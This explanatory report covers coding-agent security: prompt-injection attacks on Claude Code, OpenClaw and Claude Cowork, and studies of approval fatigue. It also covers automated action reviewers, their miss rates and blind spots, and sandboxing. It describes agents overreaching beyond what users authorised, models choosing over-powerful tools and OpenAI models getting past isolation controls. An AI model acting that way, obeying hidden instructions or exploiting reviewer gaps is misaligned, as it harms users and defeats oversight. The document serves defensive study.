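Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that led Claude Code in auto mode to run malicious code from a downloaded archive. He said it worked 80 percent of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later accepted a reader's point that this was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the website. The attack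 therefore doesn't contradict the zero, but it means an agent can resist every hidden instruction in a test and still run an attacker's code.

### From demonstrations to real attacks

Much of the public evidence about prompt injection comes from researchers who attack their own accounts or a company's test system. In *AI agent security* (July 2026), Constantin counted four research teams that had broken AI agents within ten days. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack a vending machine agent at the company's office. According to TechRepublic, the agent cut the price of an item worth more than $100 to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

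In February, MITRE (2026), a nonprofit research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, examined four security cases involving OpenClaw, two of which relied on hidden instructions. In one, researchers published a poisoned "skill", an add-on that extends what the agent can do, with hidden text that could make the agent run code on the user's computer. They also exploited flaws in the skill registry to give the add-on more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, which made it look trustworthy. In the other, the security company HiddenLayer built a web page that imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to control the model. The agent ran a command without approval, which planted lasting instructions that an attacker could use to keep directing it.

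The remaining two cases were closer to conventional security failures. In one, a researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages, and in the other, a software flaw let a malicious link take over the computer of anyone who clicked it. MITRE also found that OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and add-on output in memory in the same way, without recording how far to trust each one. A week later, a sentence from a stranger's website could therefore look the same to the agent as an order from its owner.

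Researchers found or demonstrated all four weaknesses, so the study is evidence of what attackers could do, not of losses they had caused. By August 2026, however, criminals were developing tools for attacking agents with hidden instructions, according to Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. The January attack on Cline, which began with a bug report, had already reached thousands of computers.

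In September 2025, Willison told The Economist that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars through prompt injection, and worried that people would not take the risk seriously until someone did. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, which included sham job interviews, and hijacked an AI tool.

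The tool was one of Binance's own. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element of the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. Hijacking a tool does not require prompt injection, since an attacker with an employee's login could instruct it directly. The theft is therefore weak evidence about hidden instructions and better evidence that attackers who have already got into a company can use whatever access its agents have. A model that is good at spotting suspicious web pages may do nothing to stop them.

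## Approval of each action, by people and by a second model

An approval prompt pauses the harness before an action runs so that a person can allow or refuse it. In principle this protects against all the failures described so far, because a person can refuse to delete a database whether the command came from the agent's bad guess, a stranger's request or an instruction hidden in a web page. But it works only if the person reads each prompt, understands what the command would do and compares that with what they asked for, sometimes hundreds of times a day.

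### How people answer approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, Anthropic reported in August 2026. This doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are routine and even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, which use ordinary language and cover a whole task, while a prompt may show one line of code from the middle of a task. But users can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. The rejection rate is therefore evidence that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a harmful step in one.

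Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent that they skim them and 20.6 percent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people are poor judges of their own attention. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee felt that prompts cancel out an agent's speed, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

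Reading an approval prompt doesn't help much if it leaves out important information. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few had both problems). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script would do.

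By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A "don't ask again" click applies to every later session, even if the user made it out of fatigue.

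### From approving to interrupting

Users also delegate more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

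Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. The Decoder reported the same study more sceptically, writing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but about 91 percent of experienced users' turns still ran uninterrupted.

The reasons people gave for interrupting Claude support the sceptical reading, at least on safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). People also interrupt only after the agent has started to act. That would have been too late for the PocketOS database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

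Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users who needed a while to find the setting they wanted. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those who trusted the tool from the start.

Anthropic also examined individual tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise least closely where the work is hardest to check. Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the real shares are probably lower.

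### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that compared human review of Claude Code's actions with auto mode, in which a second model reviews them. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

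The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 percent). The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human approval to the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People refused 15 percent of the commands that the reviewer also blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed. If people and the reviewer made mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses, not 6. The commands the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a second check adds less than its own catch rate suggests.

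Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's refusal rate stayed about the same. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the approvals early in a session, when testers already approved about five out of six dangerous commands. They may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm.

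The experiment has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result a week before making auto mode the default on several plans. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had something to lose and known which folders mattered. Each tester was given only one planted command, so the results can't show whether some people are reliably careful. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the experiment provides little evidence about deletions that are fine in one project and disastrous in another.

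Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Another model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. These rates apply only to flagged sessions. Users chose their own mode, so people who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. Still, the results from these real projects agree with the experiment.

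### How an automated reviewer decides

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to correct the date on an invoice and push the fix. The agent searches the project and reads some files. The harness runs these actions immediately because they use tools on a fixed list of those that can't change anything. The agent then edits a file inside the project. The harness also allows this without review, since the developer can inspect such edits through git.

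Next the agent runs the tests from the shell. Shell commands, web requests, connections to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer normally go to the reviewer, unless the user has written a narrow rule that allows them. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the agent bypass the reviewer.

The reviewer begins with a fast filter. A model told to block when in doubt answers with a single token, yes or no. The filter lets the test command run. If the push then fails and the agent tries to overwrite the shared history, the filter would probably flag that command. In that case the model gets the same input again, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for.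 Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

The reviewer's input contains only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. It also removes tool outputs, which could contain hidden instructions. Without those outputs, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't check whether the ID came from a search or the agent made it up.

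After a block, the harness sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer route rather than a workaround. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval through ordinary prompts. If the agent is running without a screen for answering them, the session ends instead. When one agent delegates work to another, the reviewer checks the assignment before the second agent starts, because after that the first agent's instructions look as if they came from the user. The reviewer also checks everything the second agent did before the results go back, in case hidden instructions took over that agent during the task.

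### How often Claude Code's reviewer is wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic tested this design on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases of overreach that employees had refused at the time or flagged later, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter and second look |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
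| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look cuts the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic accepts this because a reviewer that blocked one ordinary action in twelve would be nearly as disruptive as the prompts it replaces. False alarms still probably outnumber real catches. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, for example, and the reviewer missed 17 percent of those, it would block about 48 ordinary actions for each dangerous one it caught. The agent handles most false alarms itself by retrying, before a person has to step in.

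The 17 percent miss rate is about 9 of 52 cases, and a sample this small leaves a lot of room for chance. By the usual 95 percent standard, a true miss rate *p* is compatible with the result if the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of it:

|0.173 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/52)

Solving this shows that the reviewer might miss about 9 to 30 percent of overreaching actions. The calculation also assumes that the 52 cases are typical, although they include only overreach that somebody noticed.

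Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer using some of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into records of real coding sessions. When Apollo tested the reviewer again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. But Apollo designed these attacks to be malicious, and overreach by an agent that is trying to help looks more like ordinary work, so the 7 percent does not replace the earlier figure of 17 percent.

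### OpenAI's and Cursor's reviewers

OpenAI's Codex also has an automated reviewer, but it examines fewer actions. Codex normally works in a sandbox without network access, where it can edit only certain folders. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer handles only requests to act outside the sandbox, which would otherwise go to a person.

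*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user therefore answered 3 questions instead of 720, consistent with the roughly 200-fold reduction the paper reports overall.

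They also report that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of the requests that users had approved in a sample of OpenAI's own traffic. This shows that it rarely blocks actions users would allow, but it is weak evidence of good judgment, because people who approve almost everything are easy to agree with. The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of artificial cases of overreach.

Cursor, whose coding agent deleted the PocketOS database, has made a similar reviewer the default for new users. The reviewer uses a small model that can open files, including a script the agent wants to run, before deciding. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from about twelve hours of their colleagues' work, along with artificial dangerous cases. They also repeated the tests to find cases the reviewer allowed on some runs and blocked on others,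 which usually meant the policy was unclear.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most actions other than reading and editing files in the project | Requests to leave the sandbox | Actions not covered by a sandbox or a list of allowed commands |
| What the reviewer can use | User's messages and tool calls | Those plus tool outputs and the agent's visible messages; it can run read-only checks | The action, the user's request and files in the project |
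| Blocked | 0.4% of ordinary actions | About 1% of reviewed requests | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Published miss rate for overreach | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases | None |
| When the user is consulted | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or if the agent asks | If the agent finds no safer route; the turn stops after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | About 7% of chats have at least one interruption |

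Readers can't use these figures to rank the products, because each company chose its own test and reviews a different set of actions. Cursor's 4 percent, for example, may include many dangerous actions that the reviewer was right to block.

Cursor's reviewer can open a script before it runs, but this is only a partial fix, because a command may call a chain of scripts or a compiled program that no reviewer can easily read. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. With existing systems in place, the harm occurred in 35.3 to 94.1 percent of the tasks.

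Their alternative first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A model then receives a short report of what changed, which files the command read and where it tried to connect. If the model allows the command, the changes stay; otherwise, the system restores the earlier state. This reduced the share of tasks in which harm occurred to 7.8 percent and blocked only 1 percent of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. But it works only for effects inside the copy. Restoring the earlier state can't recall a sent email, for example, so the test version disabled outside connections.

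### Why consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, it treated a single earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed the benefits.

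A reviewer can usually judge how dangerous an action is mostly from the command and its target. Overwriting shared git history, for example, is risky whoever asked for it. Whether the user consented depends on what they meant, and they may have said very little. People judge consent from background knowledge that may never appear in the conversation, such as which branches belong to a colleague.

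*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) is an independent test of the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. The tasks deliberately left the limits of the request vague. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments without saying that it should delete only the user's own files. The reviewers approved 54 percent of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 percent in Qwen Code and 93 percent in Codex.

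Yang and colleagues then had the reviewers judge the same actions again, once with the original request and once with a sentence that stated its limits.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% and 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% and 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% and 2% |

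Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. The reviewers couldn't have known these rules, so the high miss rates reflect missing information more than poor judgment. The rates also come from small samples and a benchmark designed to be ambiguous. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of the 24 actions in the original run and 16 when it judged them again.

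Trębacz and colleagues found in OpenAI's tests that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and the user's intention. Yang and colleagues saw no such benefit. When they replaced Codex's reviewer with a stronger OpenAI model, the number of missed actions rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. Claude Opus 5.5 missed just one of 24 in Claude Code, but only because it refused to answer at the second stage and the harness treats a missing answer as a block. In another set of tasks, it wrongly blocked 134 of 224 authorized actions, up from 23. A stronger model can reason better about a request, but it still can't work out a limit that the user never stated.

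A reviewer may recognise that an action lacks consent and still approve it. Codex's reviewer rates authorization and risk separately. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 actions low for authorization and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. In explaining 15 of those approvals, it described the action as small, limited or reversible. This resembles what Zhang and colleagues suspected of the agents themselves, that they give more weight to harm than to permission.

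Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues added the limits to the 128 vague tasks and ran them again, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But those limits were always complete and correct because the researchers took them from the answer key. An owner would have to think of every relevant limit before the agent reached it.

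### Rules that users write in advance

Owners can be asked to set limits before an agent starts work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other 7, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond them.

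One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. Another 44 had an automated reviewer that allowed 8 actions and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that overreached. The remaining 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

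| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, 97 of 245 actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant made a request. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, a person approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action without blocking any necessary one, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They didn't know what would come up that day, so it was reasonable to leave decisions for later.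 They also felt no less in control than the other groups did.

The difference between personal rules and approving every action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between personal rules and the automated reviewer did not. Yan added people to the rules group after the random assignment, though the result was similar without them. People with their own rules approved more of what they were asked about, perhaps because having set a rule made them feel protected, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation.

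The middle group's automated reviewer passed every overreaching action to a person, so the 53.9 percent measures people's decisions, not the model's. These people answered 10 prompts instead of 18 but were no better at refusing overreach. Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to more careful answers, at least when a whole session takes a few minutes.

People in Yan's study refused overreach far more often than Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Yan's prompts may be part of the reason, since they described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. But the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this. Yan's used everyday errands rather than shell commands, and some of the overreach was mild. For example, almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many owners would probably have welcomed the call.

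### Whether a model should replace the person

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The reviewing model misses 17 percent of overreaching actions, so a person has to catch more than about five in six to do better. Few people manage this when they answer prompts all day, but an engineer might if only one command that afternoon touches the company's live database. In August, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

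Another objection is that users can't easily inspect or correct the reviewer. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) studied 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found that the commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer with little transparency or control. Users can customise some reviewers' policies, but a model still interprets the text, so the same rule may produce different decisions. A flaw in a widely used reviewer can also do more harm than one developer's inattention on a single project, because it affects everyone who relies on the reviewer, and an attacker can practise exploiting it in private.

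The most basic objection to approval by a second model is that the model only estimates whether the owner would agree, whereas an owner who knowingly approves a deletion authorizes it. If the model allows a deletion and its estimate is wrong, the deletion was never authorized, and no person made the decision. Asking the owner can also bring out a limit that the owner forgot to mention, which may be one reason why agents that consulted their owners overstepped less often in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

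The companies reply that the alternative to a model reviewer is often little or no human review. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with permission checks off, and many of the remaining users had rules that allowed almost any command. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". A reviewer that stops most overreach is clearly better than no check at all, even if its true miss rate is near 30 percent. Anthropic also opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

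Both companies sell agents that are worth more when they run without interruption, but the reply is still convincing where people had already stopped reading the prompts or had turned the checks off. It is a weaker argument for changing everyone's default. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was meant for people who skip permission checks and for tasks where approving by hand isn't worth the effort. In August, it made auto mode the default on several plans and automatically switched users who had never chosen a mode. Some of them had presumably kept the old default because they read the prompts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the built-in starting mode on every plan.

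The reply also assumes that the prompts stay as they are. People won't carefully read hundreds of raw commands, but that is little evidence of how they would respond to a few clear questions. Some products, such as the coding agent Devin, ask for approval of a plan instead of each step, and the rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people engage with such questions. But a plan can't cover unexpected obstacles, and overreach often begins with those. An automated reviewer could watch for departures from the approved plan and ask the person only about those. None of the experiments so far has tested that combination.

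## Restricting access and making actions reversible

Restricting an agent's access limits what it can do, whereas a reviewer, whether a person or a model, has to judge what it is trying to do. If an agent's database login allows reading but not writing, the agent can't delete records by mistake, through overreach or on an attacker's instructions, even if nobody recognises the attempt as dangerous. OpenAI's Codex documentation distinguishes the sandbox mode, which sets what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which sets when it must stop and ask.

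In an Anthropic exercise, an employee unknowingly pasted harmful instructions into Claude Code, which followed them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that when such a request comes from the user, only limits on the agent's environment work, namely network limits that block uploads and file restrictions that keep credentials out of the agent's reach.

Owners can't rely on agents to limit themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether eleven models would pick a more powerful tool when a less powerful one was enough. Across 544 scenarios, six of them picked the more powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). They did so more often after another tool had failed.

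However, a sandbox that lets an agent edit a folder allows disastrous deletions there as well as useful ones, and most limits also block some legitimate work.

### Files and programs

An operating system can confine a program to certain folders. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can read files elsewhere on the computer but change only those in the project folder. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the same limits apply to every script or program that a command starts. This makes a broad rule such as `Bash(python:*)` less dangerous, because a script still can't change files outside the folder.

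A process sandbox like this one shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, with the user's other programs, so a flaw in the kernel could let the agent escape. A virtual machine imitates a separate computer, with its own kernel and only the folders that the user shares with it, so it isolates the agent more strongly but starts more slowly. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a process sandbox whose limits can tighten during a task. For example, a script could have network access while it installs packages and lose it before running unreviewed code.

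OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and that the company is now building more isolated sandboxes. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) propose passing all of an agent's network and storage traffic through a separate virtual machine, so that the limits hold even if the agent takes full control of its own machine. In their tests, file performance and the delay for short network messages worsened by less than 15 percent. Network bandwidth fell by half or more, but they found little effect on typical agent tasks.

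### Network destinations

Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic points out that an agent with free network access could leak any sensitive file it can read, while an agent with free access to the file system could escape the sandbox and get onto the network.

The usual way to limit network access is an allowlist, a list of approved addresses. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's rules for its own staff. Codex can connect to expected destinations, is blocked from certain others, and needs approval for any unfamiliar domain. Administrators can set requirements that individual users can't override.

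GitHub's cloud agent also has a firewall with an allowlist. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to connect to it, so code reviewers can see the attempt. But the firewall applies only to programs that the agent starts through its shell tool.

An approved destination may also offer more functions than the owner intended to allow. Claude Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers to work, so its allowlist permitted that traffic. Someone outside the company showed that hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account on those same servers. The filter checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. It now suggests treating each allowlist entry as permission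 to use every function available at that address. By that standard, an entry for a code-hosting site or a shared document service permits many functions.

### Credentials and least privilege

An agent can't leak a credential that never enters its sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent's git program holds only a limited credential for a proxy, which checks each request, adds the real GitHub token and passes the request on.

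Least privilege means giving a program only the access its present task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which this can apply. Take the agent that was asked to email the team about a failing test:

- **Tools:** the harness doesn't show it a payment tool.
- **Calls:** it can use the email tool only when the current step requires an email.
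- **Arguments:** it can write only to the team's addresses.
- **Data:** the harness removes customers' details from the test log before the agent reads it.
- **Delegation:** a helper agent gets only the access that its part of the job requires.

Limiting the arguments the agent could pass to its tools would have defined who "the team" was, and the customers' addresses would have stayed out of the message if the data it could use had also been limited.

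Narrow scope and early expiry also make stray credentials less dangerous. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted the database with a token limited to web domains, or with one that had expired. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies warned in May 2026 that attackers can steal keys that organisations share among several agents or never change. Their examples of excessive access included a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They advised organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

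Someone still has to decide which permissions each task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a small model could do this from the task's description. The test used 15 permissions in an invented company with six departments. Each permission counted for one, two or three points depending on how dangerous it was, and an agent with all 15 would score 31.

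Limiting each agent to the permissions its department uses removed 27.9 percent of this exposure. Having the model also choose permissions for each task raised the reduction to 84.4 percent, leaving about 5 of the 31 points on average. Most of the unnecessary access therefore came from permissions that the department used but the task did not need.

However, 21 percent of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, so the agent would have failed or had to ask for more. Noyan had set a limit of 10 percent in advance for practical use. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, left only 11 percent of tasks without a permission they needed, but it gave unnecessary permissions in 42 percent of tasks, compared with 23 percent for the small model. The 84.4 percent figure also includes permissions the model wrongly removed. An attacker who can alter the task description can obtain extra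 permissions, so the method works best when the description comes directly from the owner.

Noyan treated sending email outside the company as a separate permission and simulated replacing the model's judgment with a fixed list of approved recipients. The share of tasks that lacked a permission fell from 21 to 18 percent, and the model's decisions became more precise overall.

### Shell, email, git and browser

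These limits take different forms for each kind of access.

| Access | A practical restriction | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | A sandbox or virtual machine with one project folder, no stored credentials and few network destinations | The agent damages the project folder |
| Email | Drafts without sending, or sending only to approved addresses | The owner sends a wrong draft without reading it, or an approved recipient gets private data |
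| Git | Pushing to one branch, with rules that protect the main branch | Someone merges faulty code without a proper review |
| Browser | A separate profile, logged in only to the sites the task needs | The agent misuses an account on one of those sites |

Email providers don't always offer a permission that allows saving drafts but not sending. In that case, the harness can store the login where the agent can't read it and provide a tool that only saves drafts. This fails if the agent also has a shell that can read the login, so the restrictions have to cover all the tools together.

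GitHub's *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot cloud agent* describes strict limits on the agent's use of git. The agent can push to only one branch and can't run git commands such as `git push` directly. It opens a draft pull request, which it can't mark as ready for review. By default, automated workflows (jobs that can test or deploy the code) don't start until someone with write access has reviewed the changes and clicked a button. The person who asked for the work can't approve the pull request, so if the repository requires approval, a second person has to give it. GitHub also hides from the agent any comments by people without write access, which removes one route for hidden instructions.

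A separate browser profile has its own cookies. If the owner logs in to the airline there but not to the bank, the agent won't find an active session when it opens the bank's site in that profile. But the profile doesn't limit what the agent does on the airline's site. An agent with a shell on the same computer might also be able to copy the cookies from the owner's main profile, so a browser inside a virtual machine is safer. Alpert expects agents in companies to get their own credentials, with fewer permissions than the person who started them.

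### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's products show how the choice of isolation depends on the work and on the user. Its May 2026 account compares three of them.

| | claude.ai, when it runs code | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Process sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Blast radius | The container | The project folder | The folders the user shares, plus any connected services |
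| Demands on the user | None | Must understand shell commands to answer prompts | No need to read commands, but must choose what to share |
| Main cost | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's files | Weaker isolation | A full virtual machine has to start |

The container (an isolated environment for running programs) disappears after the session, so a mistake there does the user very little harm. But an agent in that container can't fix a project on the user's laptop. Claude Code can, and it originally relied on approval prompts for protection. Anthropic considered this reasonable because most users were developers who could read the commands, but within weeks users began approving commands carelessly.

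Adding the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal use. This doesn't show that the agent did less harm, but the remaining prompts are more informative because they mostly concern attempts to cross the sandbox's boundary. Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, recalls that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users there could either approve nearly every command or give the agent full access without approval.

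If the user agrees, a process outside Claude Code's sandbox can run a command without the sandbox's protection, so a tired user's click or a persuasive hidden instruction can undo that protection. Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to judge shell commands, so the company wanted a limit that doesn't depend on that judgment. Users or administrators can make a shared folder read-only, or let the agent edit files there but not delete them, though an agent that can edit a file can still overwrite it with nonsense.

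At first, the whole agent ran inside Cowork's virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside the machine. Only the code that the agent executes still runs inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the limits on file and network access still apply to that code.

Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Security software on an employee's computer can detect that Cowork's virtual machine is running but can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company may have to choose between limiting what an agent can reach and observing it more closely.

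Connectors, which link an agent to services such as a mailbox or calendar, widen its access again. A virtual machine protects the files on a laptop, but not email on a remote server once the user has connected the account. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* gives the example of IronClaw, an agent that sandboxes the tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through a connector's server. A remote connector may also change after the user has approved it.

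Anthropic found that established isolation software worked reliably across its products, but the parts it added itself had flaws. In Claude Code, for instance, settings in a downloaded project could take effect before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this, but an owner who builds a custom sandbox will probably make similar mistakes and have fewer people looking for them.

### An execution environment that tracks private data

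An allowlist controls where an agent can send data but not which data it sends. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, April 2026) presents GAAP, a system that controls both.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a file to Alice. The model writes a short plan in a simple language to read the file, look up Alice's address and send the message. A separate program, not the model, runs the plan and attaches a label to each piece of private data. Anything derived from the file keeps the file's label. Before sending the message, the program checks whether the user has allowed this file to go to Alice. If there is no earlier decision, it prompts the user for one and can save the answer for next time.

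GAAP also records what it has disclosed to each service. If an airline received the user's passport number yesterday, GAAP treats a confirmation from the airline today as possibly containing that number, and checks before forwarding it to a friend. The company that supplies the model also counts as an outside party, so the model can't read private data without permission.

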